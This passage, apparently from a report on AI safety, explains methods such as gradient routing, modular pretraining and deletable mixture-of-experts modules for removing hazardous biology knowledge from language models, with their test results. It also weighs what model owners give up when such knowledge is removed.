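A filter can remove only the dangerous text it recognises, and the model trains on whatever the filter misses. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed letting the model learn the material but confining it to a part of the model that the developer can later delete. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved the method and tested it on a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia.

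The researchers reserved a small share of each layer for biology. When the model trained on an article labelled as biology, only the reserved weights changed. For some of the other articles, they switched the reserved weights off so that the rest of the model learned to work without them. The whole model trained as usual on the remaining articles. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

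The method tolerates mistakes in the labels, because unlabelled text on the chosen subject still mostly changes the reserved part. In another experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model on English and Spanish stories and tried to confine Spanish to the reserved part, but left a fifth of the Spanish, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted that part, the model knew only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from about one million tokens.

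Restoring the biology took 350 steps of fine-tuning, the same as with a strict filter and seven times as many as with RMU. Reaching the same general ability required about 5 or 6 per cent more computation. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) applies a related idea to language models with up to 5 billion weights, adding a removable module for each topic to a common core.

These methods require training a new model. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) instead tried to separate the knowledge in existing models with roughly 26 to 35 billion weights. Their method needs a mixture-of-experts model, in which part of each layer is divided into many small networks, called experts, and only a few are used for each token. They added eight experts to each layer, trained the model to use them for dangerous subjects, and then deleted them. They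 then used a light round of RMU to remove the dangerous knowledge that remained.

The table gives scores on the public biology test, in per cent:

| Model | Original | Experts deleted | Deleted after further training | Best older method after the same training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 83.2 | 32.4 | 42.8 | 76.0 |
| Intern-S2 | 83.4 | 29.6 | 55.0 | 75.6 |
| Gemma 4 | 78.9 | 33.6 | 41.3 | 60.8 |

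For the last two columns, Jin and colleagues did the further training on the complete model, with the extra experts in place to absorb any new biology, and deleted those experts afterwards. This is useful to a developer who wants to keep improving a model before release, but it doesn't test tamper-resistance. Someone who downloads the public version doesn't have the extra experts, so whatever they teach it will go into the remaining weights.

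On Intern-S2, deleting the experts lowered the biology score only from 79.4 to 64.3, and the RMU cleanup accounted for the rest of the drop. Fine-tuning quickly undoes RMU, so an attacker could probably recover much of the lost knowledge. Filtering and the kind of confinement that starts with a new model have better evidence than the other methods here, but only from much smaller models. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights as the models in *Deep Ignorance*.

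### What the owner gives up

A mine laid without its explosive charge is useless to an enemy who digs it up, but it also won't stop a tank. Similarly, a model that never learned about dangerous viruses can't help either a thief or its owner with that subject. It can still write letters and correct code, so the loss matters only to an owner who wanted the missing ability.

Many owners don't need their models to learn dangerous material. A company that sells a general assistant earns little from questions about making viruses more infectious, and can leave the subject out with some extra computing. According to Fortune, OpenAI said it had filtered hazardous biological material from the training data of the open-weight model it released in August 2025. But a laboratory that develops vaccines needs a protein model that has learned about viruses, and an army needs target recognition in the software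 that steers its drones, even though the enemy may recover a copy from the wreckage.

The loss also spreads to neighbouring subjects. Jin and colleagues' models lost 4 to 6 points on a general knowledge test when the researchers removed the biology. Ten biology and health subjects made up 15 per cent of the questions but accounted for 57 to 75 per cent of the drop, so a medical student would notice a larger loss than the average score suggests.

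An owner who needs the ability can keep a second, complete model for trusted users. Shilov and colleagues' method produces both versions in one training run. Rathi and Radford think a developer could also add the missing material to a filtered model later without retraining it from scratch. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a cheaper option that makes use of one of filtering's weaknesses, which is that a filtered model can still use dangerous information in the text it is given. The owner could give only trusted users access to a library of sensitive documents for the model to use.

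All of these arrangements require the owner to guard the complete model, the deleted part or the library on its own servers, where a thief who wants the dangerous ability will look for it. None of them helps an owner whose device must carry the ability into enemy territory.

The sacrifice also achieves little if another developer has published an equally capable model with the material left in.
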